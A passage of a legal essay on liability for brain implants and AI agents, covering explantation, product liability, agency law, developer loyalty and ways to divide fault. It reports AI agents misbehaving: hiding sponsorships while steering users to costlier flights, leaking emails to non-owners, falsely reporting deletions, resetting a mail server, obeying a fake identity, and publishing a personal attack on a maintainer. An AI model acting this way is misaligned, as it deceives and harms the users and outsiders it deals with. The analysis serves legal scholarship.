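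Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications relevant to removing implants. One publication reported temporary changes in behaviour, mostly confusion, after 4.2% of procedures. Another described a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose symptoms did not improve but who became much happier and asked to keep the stimulation. Her request makes it hard to call the change an intrusion.

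In these documented cases, the harm fell mostly on patients and their families. The crimes and crashes in the legal literature are largely invented. Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2021), in *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks*, discuss hypothetical patients who cause harm after a personality change, a malfunction, a decision by a closed-loop AI system or an attack by a hacker. *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* presents a hypothetical collision between two drivers wearing devices that alter brain activity. One driver argues that his device made him concentrate, so he must have been careful, while the other argues that his device influenced him, so he was not fully in control. Both rely on the manufacturers' promises, which are poor evidence of either driver's state of mind.

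A patient who steals or gambles because stimulation has weakened his restraint usually knows what he is doing, so the defence of automatism does not fit. A close comparison is the English case *R v Kingston* (1994). The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a person whose inhibitions have been lowered can still form an intention, and it restored the conviction of a man who said someone had secretly drugged him. On that reasoning, a stimulated patient would be guilty but could ask for a lighter sentence.

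Responsibility should also depend on whether patients knew about the effect and could do anything about it. *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics* (Brown, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical Parkinson's patient, Janet, who can adjust her stimulator by thought. Because stimulation can impair speech, she might turn it off to give a presentation and put up with the tremor. Brown and colleagues think such control would support her autonomy. It would also make her more responsible for her actions if she left the device on after learning that it made her reckless.

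A patient with an automatic closed-loop device has no such choice. *Staying in the Loop* warns that these devices may leave patients "out of the loop" of control, particularly in psychiatric treatment. The patient might still be at fault for ignoring earlier episodes or hiding them from the doctor. But someone in an abnormally high mood may feel better than ever and see nothing to report. A spouse is more likely to notice. It therefore makes sense to put more of the duty on the clinic, which can question relatives and check the device's records.

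### Claims against the manufacturer

Under traditional American product law, a claimant must show that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer's hands. A decoder that keeps adjusting to its user may have been safe at that point but become dangerous six months later. The claimant's best argument is that the decoder was defective from the start because the manufacturer set no limits on what it could learn, such as a maximum speed near people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes the claim easier to prove, since courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning.

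She would also have to show that the software is a product. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly if it only gives information or advice. Software that moves an arm is a much stronger candidate than software that labels a scan.

In *WHO is responsible?* (*AI & Society*, 2026), İpek and colleagues argue that the Directive still suits identifiable technical defects in fairly stable products. They propose that liability rules develop in a "Reflexive Normative Cascade", in which people have expectations of a technology before any law deals with it, experience shows where it disappoints them, and legal rules may follow in reaction. They argue that public concerns about autonomy and mental integrity have not reliably become rules about who pays.

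The paper's criticism about stability is somewhat unfair, given the Directive's provisions on learning. The paper is stronger on design choices that contain value judgements. Suppose the developer has to decide how confident the software must be before it takes over a reach. A low threshold gives the user more successful reaches but also more wrong ones. An arm with a low threshold may be working as designed when it hits someone, and a court would have to decide whether the help to the user justified the risk to visitors. The Directive's test, which is the safety that the public may expect, gives little guidance because the public has hardly any experience of such arms.

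In the United States, the visitor's claim could fail before a court considers these issues. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on such devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that ordinary negligence and strict liability claims count as state requirements, so federal law pre-empted (overrode) Riegel's claims.

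Claimants can get around *Riegel* in two main ways. They can argue that the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by departing from the approved design. They can also rely on *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), in which the court allowed claims over a pacemaker part that had reached the market through an easier route for devices that resemble older ones. A manufacturer therefore gets more protection from lawsuits if its implant goes through the stricter review.

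One argument for pre-emption is that the FDA considers everyone a device might help, while a jury sees only the person it hurt. This argument is weaker when a decoder has changed since the FDA reviewed it. However, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes to AI software in advance, and a manufacturer would probably argue that this approval covered anything the decoder learned within the plan. If courts accepted that and also held users strictly liable, the manufacturer could owe the visitor nothing for a movement its software selected, and the man could owe her full compensation.

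### Patients who lose their implants

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant from the company NeuroVista in 2010. Electrodes on her brain sent signals to a device in her chest, and an algorithm trained on her own seizures warned her when one was coming. The warnings gave her time to take medication, and the seizures stopped. "We became one," she told the New Yorker. In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant.

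Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed a participant in such a trial over six years. They report that she suffered lasting trauma after the device was removed, and argue that the removal may have infringed her rights by taking away abilities she had gained with it. Later papers call her Patient R and describe the removal as non-voluntary. Leggett's own account in the *New Yorker* differs a little. She wanted to keep the implant, but she said everyone involved was sympathetic and let her keep it as long as possible. With the company gone, nobody could have helped if the battery had run out or the site had become infected.

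Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated the same device. It correctly detected as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, and the constant warnings deepened her depression. She was relieved when surgeons took it out. Gilbert, Cook and O'Brien interviewed six participants and found that some had a stronger sense of self and control, while others were severely distressed. Any right to keep an implant should therefore belong to the patient, who must also be free to have it removed.

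Participants often agree before surgery to have the device removed when the study ends. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) accept that this consent can be valid when given, but doubt that it should determine whether the implant is removed years later, when the patient knows what living with it is like. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study and giving up the implant as separate decisions.

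These are sensible reforms, but they would not have saved Leggett's device. Surgeons generally may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, whatever she signed earlier. But no one had a duty to maintain the implant if she kept it.

Users of Second Sight's retinal implants were left with unsupported devices. According to ACS, the company had dismissed most of its staff by March 2020. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and shut down permanently. She decided against a risky operation to remove it. Ross Doerr's doctors wanted to scan his head for a possible tumour and needed to know whether the scan was safe with his implant, but nobody at the company answered the phone.

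The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council, a government advisory body, has since recommended that manufacturers plan for long-term care, including maintenance and removal instructions that someone else could follow if the company fails. Such a plan would help patients more than a right to sue, because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages. Losing an implant can be very dangerous. Vooijs and colleagues cite Parkinson's patients who nearly died after doctors removed their stimulators.

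Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, ask whether Patient R's implant was part of her mind or only supported it. They conclude that researchers and sponsors owe continuing maintenance either way, but that the duty is stricter if the device was part of her mind. The distinction also matters outside clinical trials. If a vandal smashed a patient's robotic arm, ordinary property law would give him roughly the cost of a replacement. If the arm counted as part of his body, he could also claim for lost independence while waiting for a new one, and prosecutors could treat the attack as an assault.

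A court could protect the robotic arm as part of the man's body and still find that he did not strike his visitor. She can argue that if the arm is part of his body when someone breaks it, it was also part of his body when it broke her wrist. That seems to create a problem for him, but the law does not treat every movement of a body as its owner's act. When Leggett threw a dinner plate into the air during a seizure, her own hand did it, and nobody would say that she had chosen to.

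## Whether the law of agency fits AI agents

An AI agent is plainly separate from its user, whereas a patient can argue that an implant is part of their body. Lawyers therefore tend to compare an AI agent with a person who acts for someone else, such as an estate agent or a lawyer. Agency law makes the client bear the consequences of what such a helper agrees to, and requires the helper to be loyal to the client. American statutes already make users bear the consequences of their software's orders, but it is much less clear that anyone owes those users loyalty.

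### The elements of agency

The standard account of American agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding, but courts often follow it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) starts from the Restatement's definition, which requires both sides to consent to the legal agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. It can arise without paperwork. If you ask a neighbour to sell your car and she agrees, she is your legal agent.

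| Element | With an AI agent | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's assent | The user gives it a task and access to accounts | Yes |
| The legal agent's consent | Software cannot agree to anything in the legal sense | No |
| Acting on the principal's behalf | It pursues the user's goal, but also follows its developer's instructions | Partly |
| The principal's control | The user can instruct or stop it, but cannot see or change most of its settings | Partly |
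| Fiduciary duty | It cannot owe a legal duty or pay for breaking one | No |

The Restatement reaches the same conclusion. Only a person, an organisation or another entity with legal capacity can be a principal or a legal agent, and "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the Restatement cites a single article for this view and none of the scholars who disagreed. The Restatement also predates programs that can plan and book a holiday from a one-line request. But better software would not solve the problem of consent, because legal capacity comes from the law, not from ability. Several states have recently passed laws to deny legal capacity to AI systems.

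Incomplete control is less of an obstacle, because the Restatement accepts that principals never fully control human legal agents either. None is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". But an AI agent's developer also has control over it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that outsiders can bribe or persuade a human legal agent but cannot directly alter that person's reasoning. A developer shapes an AI agent's reasoning through training and hidden instructions, and could change overnight how the software shops without the user noticing.

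### Authority and ratification

A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a legal agent told to send a document overnight for no more than $100. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 postal service would probably be within the agent's authority if the post had been unreliable. Spending $150 would exceed that authority, and the agent might have to pay the extra $50.

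Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably relied on the principal's own words or conduct. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager usually cannot refuse to honor an order by revealing that it had privately capped the manager's spending.

If the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can still ratify the deal, but only as a whole. The shopper with forty unwanted cartridges could not keep ten and reject the rest.

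These rules suit AI agents better than the definition of agency does, because they mostly concern what the principal asked for and what the outsider believed. A court could apply them without deciding whether software can consent. The instruction "Buy ink for my printer" surely did not authorise the purchase of forty cartridges for a different printer. Apparent authority is harder to judge, because a shop that mistook the software for the shopper would have had no belief about the software's authority.

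The difficulty comes after a court finds that a shopper's agent had no authority to buy. If the agent was human, a shop that loses the sale can usually sue the agent for wrongly claiming authority. If the agent was an AI, releasing the shopper would leave the shop with nobody to sue, except perhaps the company behind the software. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that the law of agency stops being useful just when software acts beyond its user's control.

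This is a good reason for the simpler approach of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which treats the software as the user's tool. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also looks to UETA for an answer on mistaken purchases. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems*, a research project, starts from the hypothesis that existing statutes can deal directly with many of the crucial problems. That seems right for deciding who made a contract. But UETA does not require anyone to be loyal to the user, and somebody else can secretly adjust the software, which is unusual for a tool.

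### Shadow principals

A legal agent may not take secret profits from the principal's business, help the other side of a deal, or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. These duties matter because instructions are never complete. A principal who can rely on them does not have to foresee and forbid every possible betrayal.

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the software has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have worked hard to make software infer what users want, but have neglected loyalty and the interests of outsiders who deal with the software. Developers commonly train AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an AI agent could find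 the item within the budget and describe it accurately, and the user would still have overpaid by $25.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, says developers have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over AI agents that are supposed to act for the user, and calls these developers shadow principals. Lee thinks agency law cannot yet deal with them adequately, but wants to adapt it rather than abandon it. Cheong and colleagues describe a longer chain of influence. One company may train the model, another may run it, and a third may build a shopping product around it, and each can add preferences that the user never sees.

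Sometimes the user is not the principal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap seat. That agent acts for the airline, and the customer is a third party. The customer might type the same request into an independent travel assistant and could easily miss that the two act for different parties.

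There is some evidence that AI models will favour a company over a user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 models tested recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when researchers nudged them towards it. Cheong and colleagues add that models in the study hid the sponsorship from users. Because researchers wrote the instructions, the experiment shows how models respond to such instructions but not how many companies give them.

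According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft state that advertising should not influence their assistants' ordinary answers. The same paper cites research in which users failed to recognise sponsored recommendations even when the chatbot disclosed them, so a label may not be enough. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that users could add to a prompt to protect themselves. The best one, which asked for a table of options, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But a table only helps users who read it before the purchase, and people use AI agents largely to avoid comparing options themselves.

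### A flight with the developer's partner

Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Chicago. It finds one for $300 but books another for $450, because its developer earns $30 on every ticket it sells for a partner airline. The traveller also pays the developer $20 for the service.

If a human travel agent did this, the traveller could claim the extra $150, the $30 commission and perhaps the $20 fee. (Airlines pay many travel agents openly, so this assumes that the agent had agreed to act only for the traveller and hid the commission.) She could claim the commission even if the flight had cost her nothing extra. This makes the duty of loyalty a good deterrent, because a travel agent who had to pay only for proven losses could keep the profit from every betrayal that did no measurable harm.

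| Whom she might sue | What she might claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A human travel agent | The extra cost, the commission and perhaps the fee | Finding out about the commission |
| The AI agent | Nothing | It is not a legal person and owns nothing |
| Its developer | The extra cost, for breach of contract or deceptive marketing | The terms of service, and no clear duty of loyalty |
| The supplier of the underlying model | Probably nothing | No contract with her, and perhaps no knowledge of the deal |
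| The partner airline | Little, unless it knowingly helped to deceive her | It provided the flight she paid for |

She can realistically sue only the developer. If it promised to find the cheapest flight, she has a reasonable claim for the $150. But she may have no right to the commission unless a court finds that the developer owed her a duty of loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers use their terms of service to require private arbitration, prevent class actions and cap what they pay. Hardly anyone would bring a case alone over $150, so a developer could overcharge thousands of customers this way at little risk.

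Her claim would be much weaker if she had asked for "a good flight" instead of the cheapest one. The $450 flight might well be good, and the developer would have broken no specific promise, but a human travel agent who booked it would still have been disloyal. Vague instructions are normal with AI agents, so their users need a duty of loyalty more than people who specify every step do.

### Why penalties do not reach the software

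Principals and courts control human agents mainly through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that any of these will work well on AI agents. A share of the profits motivates an employee but not software, which does not need money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that programming software to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also do nothing about incompetence, which causes much of the harm.

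Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can act faster than people can check, and constant checking would defeat the purpose of delegating. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it might have the same weaknesses. Enforcement is also difficult because fines and prison do not deter software. Users can switch an agent off, although this could be costly for a business that depends on it.

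Cheong and colleagues go through the fiduciary duties one by one and argue that AI agents fail each of them. Some of their best examples come from tests by Shapira and colleagues:

- **Loyalty.** AI agents disclosed 124 emails, with contents such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.
- **Disclosure.** One AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but they were still in the memory of its current session.
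- **Care.** Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.
- **Obedience.** A false display name was enough to obtain an administrator's access, because the software could not verify who was instructing it.

These are good reasons not to give an AI agent your passwords, but weaker reasons for saying that AI agents cannot be legal agents, because humans break these duties too. An estate agent who takes a bribe is still a legal agent, and the client can sue because the agent owed them a duty. Cheong and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that nobody can hold the software accountable for a breach.

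A developer can be held responsible for an AI agent and, unlike the agent, cares about money and reputation. Cheong and colleagues accept that liability could move to the companies involved, but warn that it may be very hard to prove which of them caused the harm. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that a company facing liability might discard its logs instead of improving its product. Courts and legislators have dealt with similar problems of evidence, for example by presuming that records a defendant withholds would have counted against it.

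*Agents Aren't Agents* is most persuasive on how the legal analogy misleads consumers. People hear the word "agent" and assume that somebody owes them the loyalty that a lawyer or broker would. The paper also rejects the idea that software, having no interests of its own, is more faithful than a human, because a commission can still tempt the software's developer.

### Putting the duty on the developer

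The most promising solution is to treat the company, not its software, as the legal agent. A company can consent, owe duties and pay damages, so it can satisfy the elements of agency that software cannot. *Mobley v. Workday* allowed a claim on a similar theory, that a software supplier acted as the legal agent of the employers who used its software. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' manuscripts, and concludes that only the company could plausibly be the authors' legal agent, and that it would be fully responsible for what its software does.

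Most developers would deny that they had agreed to any such role. A denial in the terms of service would not be conclusive, because courts look at what the parties arranged, not only what they called it. However, the parties to an agency relationship can narrow many of its duties by contract, and users accept long terms without bargaining over them. Case law alone is therefore unlikely to protect users.

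Legislators have addressed this problem in other trades by imposing duties that contracts cannot remove. Cheong and colleagues cite the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which imposes fiduciary and disclosure duties on advisory firms, and California's Talent Agencies Act, which requires agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to share fees with the employers who hire their clients. A similar rule for shopping software could ban commissions that influence what it buys, or at least require that they go to the user.

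An AI agent can be loyal to its user and still refuse to help with fraud, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. A lawyer who refuses to help a client deceive a court is not being disloyal. This answers the objection that a perfectly loyal AI agent would be dangerous because it would help its user commit fraud. Cheong and colleagues call this the "AI henchman" problem, a term they borrow from O'Keefe and colleagues, and treat a developer's safety rules as another reason why loyalty must be divided. But a developer's ban on fraud is compatible with loyalty to the user, unlike a secret commission for the developer.

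Kolt raises a harder case, in which two customers' AI agents negotiate the price of a product and the same company runs both agents. A human legal agent could act for both sides only with the informed consent of both. Clicking "accept" months earlier seems a poor substitute for that consent. A reasonable minimum would be to bar the company from using one customer's secret price limit to help the other.

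Kolt would go further and have AI agents serve society's interests as well as their users'. This makes sense when a user's goal would harm other people. But a developer could also cite "wider interests" to excuse almost any choice, including the $450 flight, so a law adopting this idea would need to exclude the developer's profits from those interests. Kolt also mentions a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, adapted from work on privacy law. Applied to developers, it would make the company explain why the partner's flight was better for the traveller, which would help her because she cannot see how the software made its choice.

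### Records of authority and identity

A human legal agent can show an outsider a letter or a power of attorney. An AI agent usually has only a login, which proves that it could enter the account but not what it was supposed to do there. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the technical standards that now connect AI agents to websites and to each other. The standards can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used.

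A better record would identify the user and the responsible company, and state the task, the spending limit and an expiry date. If the shopper's order had arrived with a limit of two cartridges for a named printer, the shop could not reasonably have believed that she wanted forty for another model. The record could count against her, however, if she had written only "buy ink". Some shops would charge her maximum price if they could see it, so the system could tell them only whether a proposed order was within her limits.

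Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each AI agent to a legal person. Software would check legal rules each time the agent acts, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. They list testing as an open question, and the system would not cover unregistered agents. Simpler measures may achieve much of the benefit sooner. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than a set of rules to apply directly to software. They suggest using APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests, to limit what an AI agent can do. For instance, an airline's API could refuse any booking above a limit the traveller had set. They also want AI agents to explain themselves early enough for users to correct mistakes.

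Identity matters because agency law protects people who do not know whom they are dealing with. A human who signs a contract while hiding that they act for someone else is usually personally bound by it, so the other side can sue them. An AI agent cannot be sued, but it could at least identify itself. Developers have a reason to resist identifying their agents, as Perplexity did with Amazon, unless the law limits how far shops may use that information to exclude them.

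None of this would expose the developer's commission. To discover it, the traveller needs a record of the flights the software found and of any payment that affected the choice. Human legal agents must already keep accounts for their principals, and a statute could require the same of developers. If one AI agent passed part of the task to another, the record would also have to cover the second agent's work. A human legal agent can normally appoint a helper only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and remains responsible to the principal for what the helper does.

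### The American Law Institute's project

Official work on AI in the United States has focused more on injuries than on loyalty. In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project to develop principles for assigning responsibility for harm caused by AI systems. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project as grounded in tort law. Advisers and members met on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft, according to the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Institute will consider whether it needs a more comprehensive approach later.

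*The ALI Reporter* (American Law Institute, 2026) lists this project among those open to members but lists no revision of the Restatement of Agency, so the comment that programs are instrumentalities will probably stand for some time. Tort principles could help the visitor with the broken wrist, but they would do less for the traveller, because negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. A legislature that wanted to protect the traveller would do better to start with the rules for investment advisers and talent agencies.

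## Proposals for dividing liability

The American Law Institute is still drafting its principles on harm caused by AI, but scholars have already proposed a range of rules. These rules are easiest to compare when applied to a single accident. Suppose the visitor's broken wrist costs her 100,000 in treatment and lost earnings (all numbers in this example are illustrative). The developer of the arm's software, the clinic that supplied the arm (the deployer) and the man who used it could each have made the accident less likely.

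| Party | Precaution | Cost per arm | Cut in the chance of an accident | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A speed limit near people | 1,000 | 6 percentage points | 6,000 |
| Clinic | Training in the user's home | 1,500 | 2 points | 2,000 |
| User | Keeping every guest out of reach | 3,000, mostly in inconvenience | 1 point | 1,000 |

Without precautions, the chance of such an accident over the arm's working life is 10%, so the expected loss is 10,000. Assume that the reductions in risk from each precaution add up. The cheapest outcome is for the developer and the clinic to take precautions and the man not to, because his precaution costs three times what it saves. The other two precautions cost 2,500 and leave a 2% chance of an accident. A good rule would bring about that outcome and also ensure that the visitor was compensated if an accident still happened.

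### Negligence and objective standards

Many laws make liability depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape such laws by letting software do the work. They want courts to hold the people and companies behind the software to objective standards, which compare their conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest something like a safe harbour, in which a company that has made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement has a defence, and courts need not examine every output.

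Negligence is the most familiar objective standard, but it requires foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this requirement makes negligence hard to apply to users, because an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the email program, write the text and press send, but perhaps little else. According to the paper, the problem should shrink as the dangers become common knowledge. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes the common counterargument that only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable, which it usually is for current AI systems.

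Herbosch also uses the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which nobody has to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. On the figures above, the developer and the clinic would be negligent if they skipped their precautions, and the man would not. The developer and the clinic therefore have good reason to take care. But if they do and the arm still breaks the visitor's wrist, nobody was negligent and she bears the whole loss of 100,000.

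The incentives also depend on what the visitor can prove. Suppose that when missing training causes an accident, the visitor can prove it only half the time. The clinic's expected liability for skipping the training falls from 2,000 to 1,000, which is less than the 1,500 it would save. The developer would still install the speed limit.

Herbosch suggests two remedies. A legislature could shift the burden of proof to the defendant, as the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done in some cases. Courts could also extend the doctrine of loss of chance, which they apply mainly in medical cases. If a radiologist working without the software's label would have found the tumour 40% of the time, the patient cannot prove that the label probably caused the radiologist to miss it. Under loss of chance, the patient could recover 40% of her damages.

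### Strict and vicarious liability

If the developer is strictly liable, the visitor gets her 100,000 without proving carelessness. The developer installs the speed limit because it costs 1,000 and saves 6,000. But the clinic never has to pay, so it has no financial reason to train anyone, and the chance of an accident stays at 4%. The developer could pay the clinic to do the training, although Herbosch doubts that such bargains work well when nobody can fully predict the system.

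Strict liability could also discourage useful products. The developer of a robotic arm would pay for every wrist the arm broke, while most of the benefit would go to patients, carers and health services. Herbosch accepts this objection and proposes combining strict liability with negligence. Developers would be strictly liable except where the harm resulted from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, or where much of the product's benefit went to other people. In the second case, something like compulsory insurance would spread the cost across those who benefit. Deployers would be liable for negligence, and the freer and more informed their choice, the stricter their duty would be.

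If the arm fell outside both exceptions, this would work very well for the visitor. The clinic would train the man so that it didn't have to pay for its own carelessness, and the developer would install the speed limit and pay for the accidents that still happened.

It works less well for doctors. Herbosch thinks a doctor who uses a fairly simple classification tool and knows its limitations should bear the ultimate liability for following a wrong output. In the trial in Pakistan, however, wrong advice misled doctors even after 20 hours of training. A radiologist may know that a tool misses some tumours without knowing which ones. Herbosch's test can address this problem because it also considers how free the choice was, and the hospital chose the software.

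Another proposal is to hold whoever profits from an AI system liable for it, as an employer is liable for an employee. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who replaces a start-up's first employees with AI agents. One scrapes websites for market research, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. If employees broke the law doing this work, the company would usually be liable. Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for software. An AI agent is not a legal person, so there is no employee's wrong for which the founder could be liable.

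A legislature could solve this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. A human carer who swung an arm into a visitor would probably have been careless, so the clinic would have to pay the visitor. The clinic would then have reason to provide the training and to buy only arms with a speed limit. But if clinics could not tell safe arms from dangerous ones, the developer would gain nothing by making a safe one, and the chance of an accident would be 8%.

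Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would assign responsibility using Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts each control only their own behaviour. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it. The owner of an AI agent therefore has ultimate responsibility for it, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain of services.

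This makes the defendant easy to find, but the man with the arm probably could not pay 100,000. Liability would not make anyone safer either, because his only precaution costs more than it saves. The principle also assumes that recipients can refuse what they receive, but the man cannot inspect each movement before the arm makes it. Burgess accepts that negligent policies elsewhere in the chain could shift the blame.

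Legislators can instead divide the loss by fault, as the jury did in *Benavides*. Colorado has enacted a limited version. The 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act, described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it might help a rejected job applicant but not the visitor.

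Percentages of fault look more precise than they are, particularly where the result depends on a threshold. In many American states, a victim who was more than half to blame gets nothing. If a jury found the visitor 50% responsible because she had leaned in, she would receive 50,000, but at 51% she would receive nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites research by Best and Donohue which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% in states with such a bar than in states without one. Jurors may be choosing the outcome first and the percentage afterwards, although other differences between the states could also explain the result.

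### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance could pay the visitor while the companies still argued about fault. Yao cites proposals for compulsory insurance and guarantee funds, and notes that the insurer HSB launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. Compulsory cover would be especially useful for implants, because some manufacturers have run out of money while patients still depended on their devices.

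The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. If every developer and clinic paid the same premium, none would save money by taking precautions, and the chance of an accident would remain at 10%. Insurers can respond by charging less for safer products. A discount of 6,000 would be enough to persuade the developer to add a speed limit. However, the insurer would have to know how well the speed limit worked, which is hard to establish for a device with few users and hardly any recorded accidents.

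Insurance can work alongside liability. Insurance for robotic arms could follow the UK's model for self-driving cars, in which the insurer pays first and then claims the money back from whoever was at fault.

### Sorting cases by shared action

In *Acting with AI*, Yao tries to preserve fault by finding the point at which a person and an AI system stopped working towards the same thing. The starting point is the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared action. For two people to move a piano together, in the full sense:

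1. Each must intend that they move it together.
2. Their plans must interlock, so that each relies on the other's part.
3. Each must respond to what the other does.
4. Each must stay committed while the other does.
5. Both must know all of this about each other.

Yao does not think AI systems meet these conditions. But an AI agent can imitate some of them well enough that its user trusts it like a competent partner and stops checking its work. The conditions therefore help diagnose what went wrong by pointing to matters courts already consider: who controlled the method, what the user authorised, who relied on whom, what was foreseeable, and how far the software deviated from its task.

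| What happened | Human comparison | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controlled every step | Using an ordinary tool | The manufacturer, if the tool was defective |
| The user set a goal and the AI agent chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| The person acted on the AI system's advice | Consulting a specialist | The person, unless the system hid its uncertainty |
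| The AI agent pursued a goal nobody had given it | An employee who has abandoned the job | The developer, under strict product liability |

A court would consult the log to classify a harmful step. It would ask whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harm, whether the step fell within the AI agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, without asking for confirmation.

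One incident can fall into more than one category. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the site and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the attack before it was published. The agent began by choosing how to pursue the operator's goals, but in writing the attack it moved towards a goal of its own. The lack of review also raises the question of why the developer had not required confirmation before the agent could publish.

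Yao turns these ideas into a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Under this standard, an AI agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold a missing or incomplete log against the developer.

This would give the shopper a better argument against the developer of her AI agent, which should have asked before placing a non-returnable order, although American negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. She might still owe the shop, because Yao's framework covers compensation for harm, not whether contracts are valid. Sebastian Heyneman, whose AI agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His loss was also purely financial, so he would face the same obstacle in recovering it.

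The comparison with contractors is incomplete because a victim can sue a careless human contractor but not an AI agent. It supports releasing the user from liability but does not by itself make the developer liable, so Yao also needs the law on defective design.

These proposals are even harder to apply to neuroprosthetic devices. An arm that requested confirmation for every movement would be useless, so a speed limit is a more realistic safeguard. If a man's arm injured a visitor while reaching for a cup he wanted, and it had a speed limit, she might get nothing. If the software had instead begun reaching for something he never wanted, she could rely on strict product liability for the same injury. But to show what the arm was doing, she would need its log, which may contain the same mistake the software made about what he wanted.

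Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes, and that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

### Using the software's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, leave the existing rules largely in place and try to make fault easier to prove. They examine three features of an AI system, each as evidence about the people who built or used it:

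- The goal its developers trained or programmed it to pursue is evidence of what they intended.
- Its ability to predict outcomes, including any warnings in its logs, is evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

The second feature is the most useful in court because a developer will struggle to argue that an accident was unforeseeable if its system had logged a warning of it.

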